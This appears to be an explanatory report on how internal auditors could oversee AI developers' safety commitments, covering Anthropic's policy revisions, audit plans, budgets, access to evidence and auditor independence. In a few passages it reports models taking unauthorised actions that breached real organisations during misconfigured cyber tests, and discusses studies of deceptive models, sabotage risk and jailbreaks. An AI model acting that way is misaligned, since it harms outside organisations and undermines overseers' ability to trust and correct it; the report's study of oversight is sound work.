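In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence about the people who made them, but an auditor can't use them to establish what the company must do next time.

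The research centre GovAI takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. A broken promise does at least produce a finding, and the board then has to decide what to do about it. But if everyone expects the company to break its promises, staff may learn to treat such findings as a formality.

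The revision also changed the evidence an auditor would need. Under version 2.2, she could use internal records to compare Anthropic's models with its safeguards. Now she would also need to know how advanced Anthropic's competitors are, which the company itself often won't know. She can still check whether executives assessed their competitors' progress, recorded their conclusion and gave the same conclusion elsewhere. For example, she could report an inconsistency if they told investors that the company was far ahead but told safety staff that competitors were close behind.

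Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. Amodei called this a proactive step and said that no incident had prompted it. An auditor would need those standards in writing before January to tell whether training began because the company had met them or because the six weeks were over.

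### Reporting that a criterion was weakened

When a board properly approves a looser limit, practice that meets the new limit is not a breach. An auditor can still report the change, because companies also make promises about how they will revise their limits and goals. Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. If a team misses a target in June and the target is lower in July, the auditor can ask for a reason other than the miss and report a finding if nobody has one.

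An auditor can also show the board what a revision changed. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical risks behind the standard came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That month, it also released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections meant for more dangerous models.

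An auditor who tested insider controls that June would have had to apply the narrower standard. She could also have run the same tests against April's version and listed any control that passed only because the standard had changed. Anthropic's argument for the change may be right, but directors could judge it better if they knew which weaknesses the change had reclassified as acceptable risks.

A weaker criterion is sometimes hard to tell from a clearer one. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, their combined improvement was ninefold a year (3 × 3), and doubling that pace would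 make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress at its previous pace. Suppose progress has long been ninefold a year and would now have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what would have happened, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to catch acceleration. This reasoning is sensible, but a reader of the earlier wording might have thought this case met the threshold.

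METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

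None of this shows that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company published the change with its reasons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report. But an auditor could read the drafts and find out who asked for the revision and what measurements they had already seen, which readers of the change log can't do.

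The auditor should also check how the company decides it has met a goal. One Roadmap goal was to build an internal way of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company did this in October, nearly three months early. The goal concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison that Anthropic describes used bounties on its biological weapons filters. There may be a simple explanation, which an auditor would ask for before counting the goal as met.

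### How auditors decide what to examine

Even a clear criterion produces no findings if auditors never examine the area it applies to. Examining the area is one of the four steps from a fault to a decision, and the audit plan largely determines how likely it is to happen.

Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors draw up a plan. Auditors begin with the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, then score its risks by likelihood and impact. In the sample register, theft of a model by a foreign state scores 15, a capability evaluation that misses a dangerous ability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by staff scores 8. The auditors then trace how each risk could lead to harm and mark the points where a control should stop it. The full list of these points, any of which they could audit, is called the audit universe.

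Gomez and colleagues name five such points for a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model: the capability evaluation, the safety filter, monitoring after release, incident response and the decision to deploy. The chief audit executive chooses among them based on how much risk remains after existing controls, and the board or one of its committees approves the plan. The sample plan assigns 100 days to the evaluation, 100 to the filter, 80 to incident response and none to monitoring or the deployment decision.

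Like that illustrative plan, real plans leave things out. Directors who approve one accept that nobody will audit the rest during that period, and they can do so knowingly only if the plan lists what it omits. Later changes should also go back to them. Otherwise an executive could cancel the filter audit in April because the launch team was busy, and the directors would still believe it had taken place.

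The IIA requires auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why a year can be too long. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors who drew up a plan in September and did not revise it would have ranked this risk on outdated evidence. Revising a plan also takes little work compared with repeating the audits, for which the company may not have enough staff.

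### Auditing models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues sort possible safety audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | What they can miss | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal what the model can really do, and whether filters hold under attack | Theft of the model, and failures in the company around it | High: needs scarce specialists, can delay releases, and results age quickly |
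| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it | Medium: ordinary IT audit skills carry over, and results last longer |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, with what information, and whether they follow the framework | Technical controls that fail behind good paperwork | Low: mostly interviews and documents, and results last longest |

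Results from one level can mislead without the others. Suppose a model-level report shows that a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, which sounds excellent. If users make a million such requests, 1,000 get through. A system-level audit might find that monitoring catches 90% of those, leaving 100. Governance auditors would then ask whether the directors knew about those 100 requests when they approved the release, or had heard only the filter's success rate.

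Gomez and colleagues use the credit agency Equifax as an example of governance that looked sound when considered on its own. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed vulnerabilities it already knew about. An audit that examined only the documents could have given it a good report.

Anthropic's policy has the same gap. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but the review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes. Its reviewers could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and reached the right people even if the safeguards it described didn't work. The outside reviewers of the Risk Reports themselves don't have to test the systems either. Internal auditors could fill this gap at the system level, where Gomez and colleagues think existing audit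 methods transfer well.

### What auditors may see

Auditors may need four kinds of information, which Gomez and colleagues call structural, procedural, operational and technical. For a system that monitors how staff use an unreleased model, structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows who is responsible for the system. Procedural information, such as written instructions, shows which behaviour should trigger an alert and who should respond. Operational information, mainly interviews and incident records, shows whether anyone does respond. Technical information includes the alerts themselves, system logs, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

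Sensitivity generally rises in the same order. An organisation chart helps an attacker very little, but someone who knows what triggers an alert can avoid triggering it, and someone who steals the weights has the model. But if the company withholds operational and technical information, auditors can judge only whether a control is well designed. According to Gomez and colleagues, Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but only operational audits revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

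Auditors who can't see enough to give reasonable assurance should say so and offer only limited assurance. They can still do some useful work. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to do dangerous things, and made recommendations from the documentation alone, without the weights. A board needs to know which kind of assurance it has received, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence when the auditor saw only documentation.

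Companies can also give access without handing everything over. Gomez and colleagues set out three arrangements, which a company can combine:

- Under tiered access, general auditors read policies and governance records, while a few technical auditors can see weights and test results.
- A clean room is a closed computer environment where auditors can inspect sensitive material but can't copy it or connect to outside networks. For the most sensitive items, they may have to be physically present in a secure room.
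- Time and rate limits let an auditor examine material for a fixed period and at a controlled volume. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked under such limits when OpenAI let it read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini.

Limits on how many sessions auditors can read also reduce what they can detect. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of logged sessions. An auditor allowed to read 100 randomly chosen sessions has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. With 300 sessions, her chance is about 95%. A security team may have good reasons to cap her at 100, but if she is auditing that team, the cap should require the board's agreement, because the team would otherwise control how likely she is to find the fault.

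Every auditor with wide access is one more person who could leak information or whose account an attacker could take over. In July 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 people, partly because the company was growing. If it creates an audit function, some of the auditors will need to be in that group.

Internal auditors have one advantage over outside reviewers here because they can show directors the full evidence without publishing it. METR saw extensive non-public data for its review, but Anthropic had the right to redact such information from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what was speeding up the company's research could help others go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating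 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

### What the 2026 testing incidents showed about scope

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had taken unauthorised actions during misconfigured tests. In July, the news service Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list of complaints.

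The explanation affects where auditors look for the fault. If the models had bad goals, auditing the models is the natural way to find out. If the tests had the wrong settings, the fault was in the controls around the models, and an auditor who studied only the models could have missed it. Both could be true, since a badly isolated test can also reveal worrying model behavior.

Evaluating a model's hacking ability is itself hazardous, because testers deliberately encourage the model to attack things. But auditors may treat the evaluation only as a source of information about the model. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, the 100 days on cyber evaluations cover benchmarks, performance data, the testing method, completed evaluations and interviews with evaluators. The plan doesn't mention whether the test environment is isolated from the outside world. An audit team could do all this work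 well, conclude that the evaluation measured the model's ability accurately, and never ask whether it was safe to run.

Suppliers widen the gap because, when an outside firm builds or hosts a test, the developer may assume that the firm has checked the test's isolation while the firm assumes that the developer has. Each can then pass an audit of its own work even though neither has checked. The developer's auditors need to know who is responsible for the isolation, and they need a contract that lets them inspect the supplier's controls instead of relying on its assurances.

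One remedy is to list the test environment in the audit universe separately from the evaluation it hosts, with its own owner and criteria. At Anthropic, the August Risk Report could be a source for the criteria. It has a section on sandboxing (isolating models) during training and evaluations, and the company has promised either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in such reports or to track and report noteworthy departures. Auditors couldn't attend every test, but they could pick 20 from the past quarter and check that someone outside the testing team had confirmed the isolation before each one began, and that someone had the authority to stop the test while it ran.

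## Budget, staffing and technical skill

An audit plan lists what auditors intend to examine, but their budget determines how much of it they complete, how closely they look and whether anyone on the team would recognise a fault. Checking the isolation of 20 tests, for example, might take one auditor two weeks. An executive who controls the budget can keep bad news from the directors without altering any report, because auditors don't report on areas they had no time to examine.

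### How much a team can audit

A hypothetical team of ten auditors, each with 1,500 hours a year for audit work, has 15,000 hours in total. If an audit takes 1,000 hours, the team can complete 15 a year. A developer that needs to audit 20 areas every quarter would require 80 audits a year, so this team could complete about 19% of them. Completing all 80 would take 54 auditors.

Ten auditors would not be an unusually small team. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of 373 heads of audit by the IIA's research arm, found that organisations with up to 5,000 employees average 7.7 full-time audit staff, including people from outside firms. Financial firms with 5,001 to 10,000 employees average 51 audit staff, compared with 17 for all organisations of that size.

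Gomez and colleagues found that quarterly audits are rarely documented even in high-risk industries, where companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. On a similar schedule, the ten auditors could cover all 20 areas by auditing three of them twice a year, four once a year, four every two years and nine every three years. But this would use all 15,000 hours, leaving none for an unexpected incident. Nine areas would also go three years without an audit, during which an AI developer's models, staff and safety framework can all change several times.

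Release schedules make the shortage worse. Gomez and colleagues cite an older estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that major models come out about every 110 days, or 3.3 times a year. If the team audited only the capability evaluation, the safety filter and the deployment decision for each release, it would need to do about ten audits a year, two-thirds of its capacity. A developer that released models twice as often would need about 20, more than the team could do even if it audited nothing else.

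The audits also have to finish before their findings are out of date. Two auditors who share a 1,000-hour audit spend 500 hours each, a third of their working year, so their report takes about four months. By then the company may have replaced the model they examined. Five auditors could finish in about seven weeks, but that would tie up half the team. The audit criteria may change too. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so often in 2026 that a four-month audit could easily begin under one version and end under another.

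More auditors would shorten the delay but not remove it, because audits also take up the time of the people under audit. Safety researchers have to give interviews, find documents and then fix whatever the auditors discover. If auditors return every quarter, the researchers have less time for the work that makes models safer. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different frequencies for different kinds of audit:

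- Annual audits suit governance and stable technical systems, which change more slowly than models do.
- Audits every three or six months suit areas where something has gone wrong or a model has become unexpectedly capable. Repeated visits can show whether a repair still works after the next model update.
- A rapid review answers a narrow question within six to eight weeks. It offers only limited assurance, but it can reach the board before a launch that a full audit would miss.
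- Continuous auditing uses software to check logs and access controls all the time. It places little burden on the audited teams, but the company must first build the software and then maintain it.

For the illustrative team, a mixture of these would be far more realistic than 80 full audits. Someone would still have to decide which areas get the few thorough audits, and the people who set the budget strongly influence that decision.

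### Who controls the money

If two of a team's ten auditors leave and the chief executive doesn't replace them, the team completes 12 audits a year instead of 15. The chief executive may only want to save money, but if the three lost audits cover the areas where the company is weakest, the directors learn as little as if someone had suppressed three reports. Extra duties can also take time away from audits. Most heads of audit in the Internal Audit Foundation survey have responsibilities outside audit, most commonly fraud investigation.

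Directors can limit this influence by approving the budget together with the audit plan and asking which audits each proposed cut would remove. They might learn, for example, that saving two salaries would delay testing the security of the model weights until next year.

NASA is a well-documented case of safety staff who depended on the managers they were meant to challenge. In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) also examined NASA's organisation and found that the safety groups supporting the shuttle programme relied on the programme for most of their funding. In the board's view, this weakened them as independent advisers. The programme's managers had to meet schedules and control costs, but the safety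 advice they paid for could cause delays and raise costs.

NASA also had a safety office at headquarters, set up after it lost the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. That office wrote policy but did not run the safety groups inside the shuttle programme. The board recommended giving the office its own resources and direct authority over those groups. It also recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. This authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

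NASA carried out part of this. In 2003 it created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers study programmes' technical problems without relying on those programmes for funding. It also gave selected senior engineers, working under the agency's chief engineer, authority over technical requirements. But within a few years it moved much of this authority to its field centres, which also do engineering work for the programmes, so the separation was less complete than the board had wanted.

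The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. This doesn't show that separate funding worked, because NASA had also reduced the danger from foam and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit. NASA's safety groups were closer to a second line of defense than to internal audit. Still, the board's argument applies to any developer whose research division pays for the people who check its tests. The auditors know that the division's managers will decide their budget for next year, so the managers can influence them without making threats.

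### What determines audit budgets

Studies of ordinary companies suggest that audit teams get more money when directors take an interest in their budgets. *Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing* (2005) covers 217 mid-sized companies and found that audit budgets were larger where the board's audit committee reviewed them. Budgets were also larger at companies that were bigger, had more debt or generated more cash, and smaller at companies that outsourced more of the audit work. The committee's review may have led companies to spend more, or companies that already valued audit may have been more likely to have the committee review the budget.

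A larger audit team isn't necessarily more independent. *A post-SOX examination of factors*, based on a survey of 173 companies after the US accounting reforms of 2002, links larger teams to better audit committee governance, but also to the practice of rotating future leaders through the audit team. Rotation brings in people who know the business, but many of them hope to work next for the executives they are auditing.

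Companies also increase audit spending in response to scandals. *Changes in Internal Auditing* (2005) reports that audit budgets, staff and meetings with audit committees increased markedly at 271 mid-sized US companies around the time of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. It also found some evidence that budgets and staff grew more at companies with stronger cash flow. A developer that followed this pattern would expand its audit team after a public failure, if it had the money, rather than beforehand, when the team would have been more useful.

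Audit budgets can shrink when attention moves elsewhere. The Internal Audit Foundation's survey found that 19% of audit teams had their budgets cut in 2025, up from 11% the year before, while the share with increases fell from 34% to 23%. The share with staff cuts rose from 11% to 18%. By the end of 2025, 30% of heads of audit said their funding was insufficient for their responsibilities, up from 22% a year earlier. In financial services, which largely avoided this trend, 40% of audit teams received more money and only 9% received less.

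The survey also linked funding to alignment with company strategy. Among heads of audit who described their teams as fully or almost fully aligned with strategy, 59% said their funding was mostly or completely sufficient, compared with 29% of those who described their teams as somewhat aligned. The Foundation encourages heads of audit to make this alignment visible. That is sensible advice for getting a larger budget, but it could distort a safety audit if the strategy is to release models quickly. Executives might be more willing to fund an audit of why launches run late than an audit of whether the last launch was safe.

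The survey can't show whether this happens, because heads of audit rated both their own alignment and their own funding, and a well-funded team may find it easier to work on strategic questions. Similarly, the studies of company budgets can identify conditions that go with higher spending, but they can't show what would happen if a company changed one of them.

### Skill and independence together

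Money can buy skilled auditors, but they may achieve little if management controls them. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested this in financial auditing in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They used a survey of 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies (the largest US companies by revenue), covering the 2009 financial year.

Abbott and colleagues counted an audit team as more competent if the people and services in its budget cost more per hour on average. They measured independence by comparing the audit committee's influence over the team with management's across several areas of oversight. Earlier studies had often asked only whether the auditors formally reported to the committee. The answers barely distinguish one team from another, because 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they did in previous research by three of the same authors.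 Abbott and colleagues also point out that a formal reporting line could be merely ceremonial.

Auditors may be less independent at companies that use audit as a training ground for managers, because they may want to please their future bosses. The same may be true at companies that rely heavily on outside providers, where in-house auditors may fear that management will replace them with more outsiders.

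The study assessed the quality of the companies' financial reports to test whether the auditors made a difference. One measure was abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, and they are abnormal when the company's normal business doesn't explain them. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts.

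Auditors effectively monitored financial reporting only when they were both competent and independent. The effect of improving either quality therefore depended on the level of the other. This may explain why a 2009 study by Prawitt, Smith and Wood had mixed results. The study added equally weighted scores for competence and independence, so strength in one could make up for weakness in the other.

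Adding the scores can mislead because the rates of detection and reporting multiply, as do the rates at the four steps from a fault to a decision. If one team detects 90% of faults but reports only 10% of those, the board learns of 9% of all faults. If another team detects half and reports half of those, the board learns of 25%. Adding the two percentages would give both teams a score of 100.

This suggests that an AI developer would make poor use of its money by hiring excellent engineers into an audit team that the head of research controls. Independence alone wouldn't be enough either, because auditors who report only to the board but can't tell a good capability test from a bad one may sincerely report finding no problems.

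The study has several limits:

- Companies with honest executives may choose capable auditors, give the audit committee real influence and also produce accurate accounts. The auditors would then appear to cause an accuracy that partly comes from the executives. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.
- Hourly cost is an imperfect measure of skill, because a team might be expensive simply because it works in New York. Abnormal accruals are also indirect evidence, and they don't prove that anyone manipulated the accounts.
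- In 2009, US companies were putting much of their audit effort into testing controls over financial reporting, following a new auditing standard. Auditors may have had more effect on the accounts then than they would in other years.

A Malaysian study shows how much such results can depend on which companies researchers include. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found that companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When they excluded companies that outsourced their audits or had political connections, those with better internal audit had fewer abnormal accruals. The excluded companies may work differently, but the first result alone would have misled readers about the rest.

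This work would be hard to repeat at AI developers. There are too few developers for a similar survey, and safety reporting has no standard measure of quality comparable to abnormal accruals in financial reporting. The claim that safety auditors need both skill and independence therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and evidence from accounting.

### Finding people with both skills

Schuett notes that few people understand both auditing and AI. His review of earlier research mentions two 2012 studies of IT audits, which are closer to safety work than financial audits are. Steinbart and colleagues found that IT audits can improve information security. Stoel and colleagues identified auditors' technical competence and their relationship with the people they audit as factors in audit quality.

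Audit teams in ordinary companies already struggle to recruit technical staff. *The evolving role of internal audit* (Tapestry Networks, 2026) summarizes meetings between heads of audit and audit committee chairs. In it, Susan Coleman of the camera maker GoPro says she competes for candidates with companies that could hire them as software engineers. Her team hires specialists in the area under audit and pairs them with an auditor. An AI developer could similarly pair someone who has run capability tests with someone who knows how to collect evidence and find the cause of a fault.

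The obvious place to find specialists is the developer's own safety team, but people from that team may have to audit their own former work. With the 12-month limit that the IIA recommends, they would spend their first year on other areas, where their knowledge may be less useful. A developer that needs the skills immediately could borrow or hire them from outside. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing an audit team:

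| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The team can be separate from management, but outsiders may think that the company is marking its own homework. | Outside specialists make important audits more credible. | The provider looks independent but may also want to sell the company other services. |
| Knowledge | Auditors know the company's systems but may lack audit experience. | The team combines inside knowledge with specialist skills. | The provider knows audit methods well but may not understand the company's technology. |
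| Security | Sensitive material stays inside the company. | The company can reserve the most sensitive material for its own auditors. | The company must share sensitive material widely or accept a weaker audit. |
| Cost and flexibility | The team takes time to build, but the company can redirect it quickly. | The company can bring in specialists when it needs them, but must coordinate their work. | The provider can start quickly, but the company must supervise it and repeatedly seek bids. |

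Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can call on outside specialists. This seems the best starting point for a developer, but Abbott and colleagues warn that outside specialists can make the team look more independent to the public while making the in-house auditors feel less secure. Much depends on who may hire the specialists. In-house auditors have good reason to worry that an unwelcome report will cost them their jobs if the chief executive can move their work to an outside firm, and less reason if the board makes that decision.

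Specialist skills are also less useful without access. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protected the evidence, but METR's experts spent their time judging answers, some of which they might have checked themselves if they had been employees.

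A company can change how much of its auditing it outsources as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its entire audit function in 2018, later combined in-house and outside auditors, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. Among the companies in Tapestry Networks' meetings, one outsources about 5,000 hours of financial control testing a year, equal to a third of the illustrative team's total, while another brought its technology audits back in-house because its auditors learned more about the company's controls each year. At an AI developer, such knowledge could help auditors notice when a familiar safeguard disappears, but they might also get so used to a weakness that they stop questioning it.

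### Computing power and engineers

While a financial auditor can do most of her work with documents and a laptop, a safety auditor who wants to repeat a capability test needs access to the model, enough computing power to run it and an engineer who can get the test working. The people under audit may control all three, so even an auditor with a generous budget may be unable to repeat the test.

Limiting an auditor's computing power reduces what she can find, just as limiting the number of logged sessions she may read does. If a model does something dangerous in one out of every 200 runs, she needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the infrastructure team allows her 100 runs a week, that takes six weeks. If the launch is two weeks away, she can complete only 200 runs, and her chance drops to 63%. The infrastructure team may have set the limit because every other team also needs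 the machines, but it still weakens the audit.

A board could prevent this by setting aside a fixed amount of computing power for audit and giving audit work priority in the weeks before a launch. The head of audit should decide how to use it without first explaining the test to the team under audit. Engineers on loan to the audit team should answer to the head of audit until the work ends, since their usual manager might otherwise call them back when it suits the manager.

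OpenAI's experience with its Superalignment team shows why such promises need precise wording. The team researched how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It did not do audits, but it also depended on scarce computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

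An auditor checking this promise would have had to establish what it meant. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 units over four years. If its total later grew to 400, those 20 units would be only 5% of it, although many people who remembered the 20% figure would have expected 80. The auditor would also need to know how much the team should have received each year, because a company could provide almost nothing for three years and still say it intended to keep its promise.

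An auditor could compare a safety team's requests for resources with what it received, and read the reasons for any refusals. A similar check is possible at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the resources for carrying out the company's safety policy. If safety teams repeatedly received less than they asked for in the month before a launch, an auditor could report the pattern to the board, even if the company had never promised the teams a particular share of resources.

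### Auditing with the developer's own models

AI developers can give their auditors early access to very capable models, which most companies can't. Audit teams elsewhere already use AI to transcribe interviews and draft documents. Jim Werner, formerly a senior audit executive at Hyatt Hotels, told Tapestry Networks that AI trained on hundreds of old audit reports could write better first drafts than people had. Genna Smith, who directs internal audit at Rayonier Advanced Materials, warned that auditors still have to read the output to check it for accuracy.

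If AI reduced the time for an audit from 1,000 hours to 600, the illustrative team could complete 25 audits a year instead of 15. If the team then needed 100 hours per audit to check the AI's work, it could complete 21. This would be a large improvement, but the team would complete only about a quarter of the 80 audits in the quarterly schedule.

AI may help even more by examining material that people would never have time to read. A human auditor might read 300 out of 100,000 logged sessions, while a model could process them all. Suppose the model flags 400 sessions as suspicious and the auditors review each one. They still don't know what it missed in the other 99,600. If they read a random sample of 300 of those and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain one. But 1% is almost 1,000 sessions, so a serious problem could remain.

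The auditors also come to depend on the technology they are auditing. A model that doesn't recognise a request as dangerous when a user makes it may not recognise it later in the logs. The tool would then be weakest in the cases that the safeguards had missed. If the audit is meant to find out whether a model deceives people, using the same model to examine the evidence makes even less sense.

Using the company's systems can also expose the audit. If the research division can read the auditors' prompts, it may learn which incident they are investigating before they ask for an interview. It could also replace the model with one that performs worse on the auditors' task, perhaps without knowing that they relied on it. The auditors would need private logs and a version of the model that other teams couldn't change.

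A competitor's model might miss different problems than the company's own model does, but using it could mean sending the company's most sensitive records to a rival. The auditors could instead run a model with publicly available weights on an isolated computer. It might be less capable, but neither the research division nor a competitor would control it or see the records. The auditors could use it to recheck a sample of sessions that the company's own model had labeled harmless, and read every session on which the two models disagreed.

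Gomez and colleagues cite a concern about infinite regress, because automated audit tools themselves need oversight. Auditors can test a tool by placing known faults in the logs and counting how many it finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, they have some evidence that it works, although real faults may be harder to recognise than planted ones. They also need people who can investigate the five it missed, and a team that reduced its technical staff after adopting AI might have no one left who can.

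## Who appoints, pays and promotes the auditors

An audit team with enough time, skill and computing power may still report less than it knows, because its members have jobs, pay and careers to protect. If the head of research influences any of these, auditors have a reason to rate his division's faults as minor, even if nobody asks them to. Open pressure is easier to spot. In a case described in FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity*, the IT director of a major US retailer wanted key findings deleted before an audit report came out. But an auditor who is worried about her next raise may leave such findings out of her first draft.

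The evidence on these personal incentives comes from corporate accounting, Indian factories and the aircraft maker Boeing. Applying it to AI developers requires inference, especially about company shares.

### Hiring and dismissal

The simplest threat to an auditor is dismissal. A board can protect the head of audit by requiring its consent before the chief executive dismisses her, but the rest of her team can still lose their jobs in a reorganisation that nobody presents as a punishment. Executives who help choose the team's members can also favour agreeable candidates, and may then never need to dismiss anyone.

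The standard advice is for auditors to report to a board committee, partly because this should make it safer to deliver bad news. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this advice in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a company and reported either to its audit committee or to its management. The researchers also varied the level of fraud risk.

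The results went against the advice. Auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, so they reported lower risk ratings to the committee. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee itself can threaten auditors' independence.

One possible explanation is that a report to management lets managers fix the problem quietly, while an alarming report to directors embarrasses people the auditor works with every day. Part-time directors may not notice if those people later retaliate against her. If this is right, a reporting line to the board helps an auditor only when the board also limits what managers can do to her.

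A later experiment gives the usual advice some support. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors evaluated faults in a company's controls. They were somewhat less likely to classify a fault in a particular process as a material weakness (a serious fault) when management, rather than the audit committee, had the main influence over the audit team.

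The same auditors were less willing to give that label to a poor "tone at the top" (the example senior leaders set) than to a fault in a particular process. An auditor at an AI developer might give a high severity rating to an access log that nobody reads but hesitate to write that the chief executive routinely overrules the safety staff, even though the second problem could affect every control in the company.

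These experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also used invented cases, so no participant risked losing a job, and real threats might have stronger effects. The results show that a board shouldn't assume its auditors are candid just because they report to it, but they don't justify having auditors report to management again.

### The next job

Many auditors don't intend to remain auditors. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that over half of the companies with an internal audit function use it to train future managers.

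Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, tested whether the prospect of a management job affects auditors' objectivity. They gave 74 internal auditors a case in which managers wanted to use aggressive accounting for the company's revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers than auditors at a company that didn't use internal audit as a training ground for management.

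To test whether a stronger board could solve the problem, the researchers also varied how much control the audit committee had over promoting auditors into senior management. Giving the committee more control made the auditors even less objective. This surprising result suggests a limit to what boards can achieve by controlling promotions, because an auditor who wants to become a manager still has reason to look like a future manager even if directors make the appointment.

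Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, varied both the career path and the reporting line. Their participants, 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry, read a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The auditors rated the investment's risks and then made an overall recommendation.

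When audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee did. Otherwise, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Training-ground auditors also recommended the investment more favourably, as management preferred.

Hoos and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. This resembles the earlier finding that auditors gave the committee the more reassuring assessment of fraud risk. Directors therefore have a reason to read the individual risk ratings as well as the recommendation on the front page.

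The experiment split 79 people into four groups of about 20. With groups that small, two of them must differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment may therefore have missed a moderate effect of the reporting line on auditors outside training programmes.

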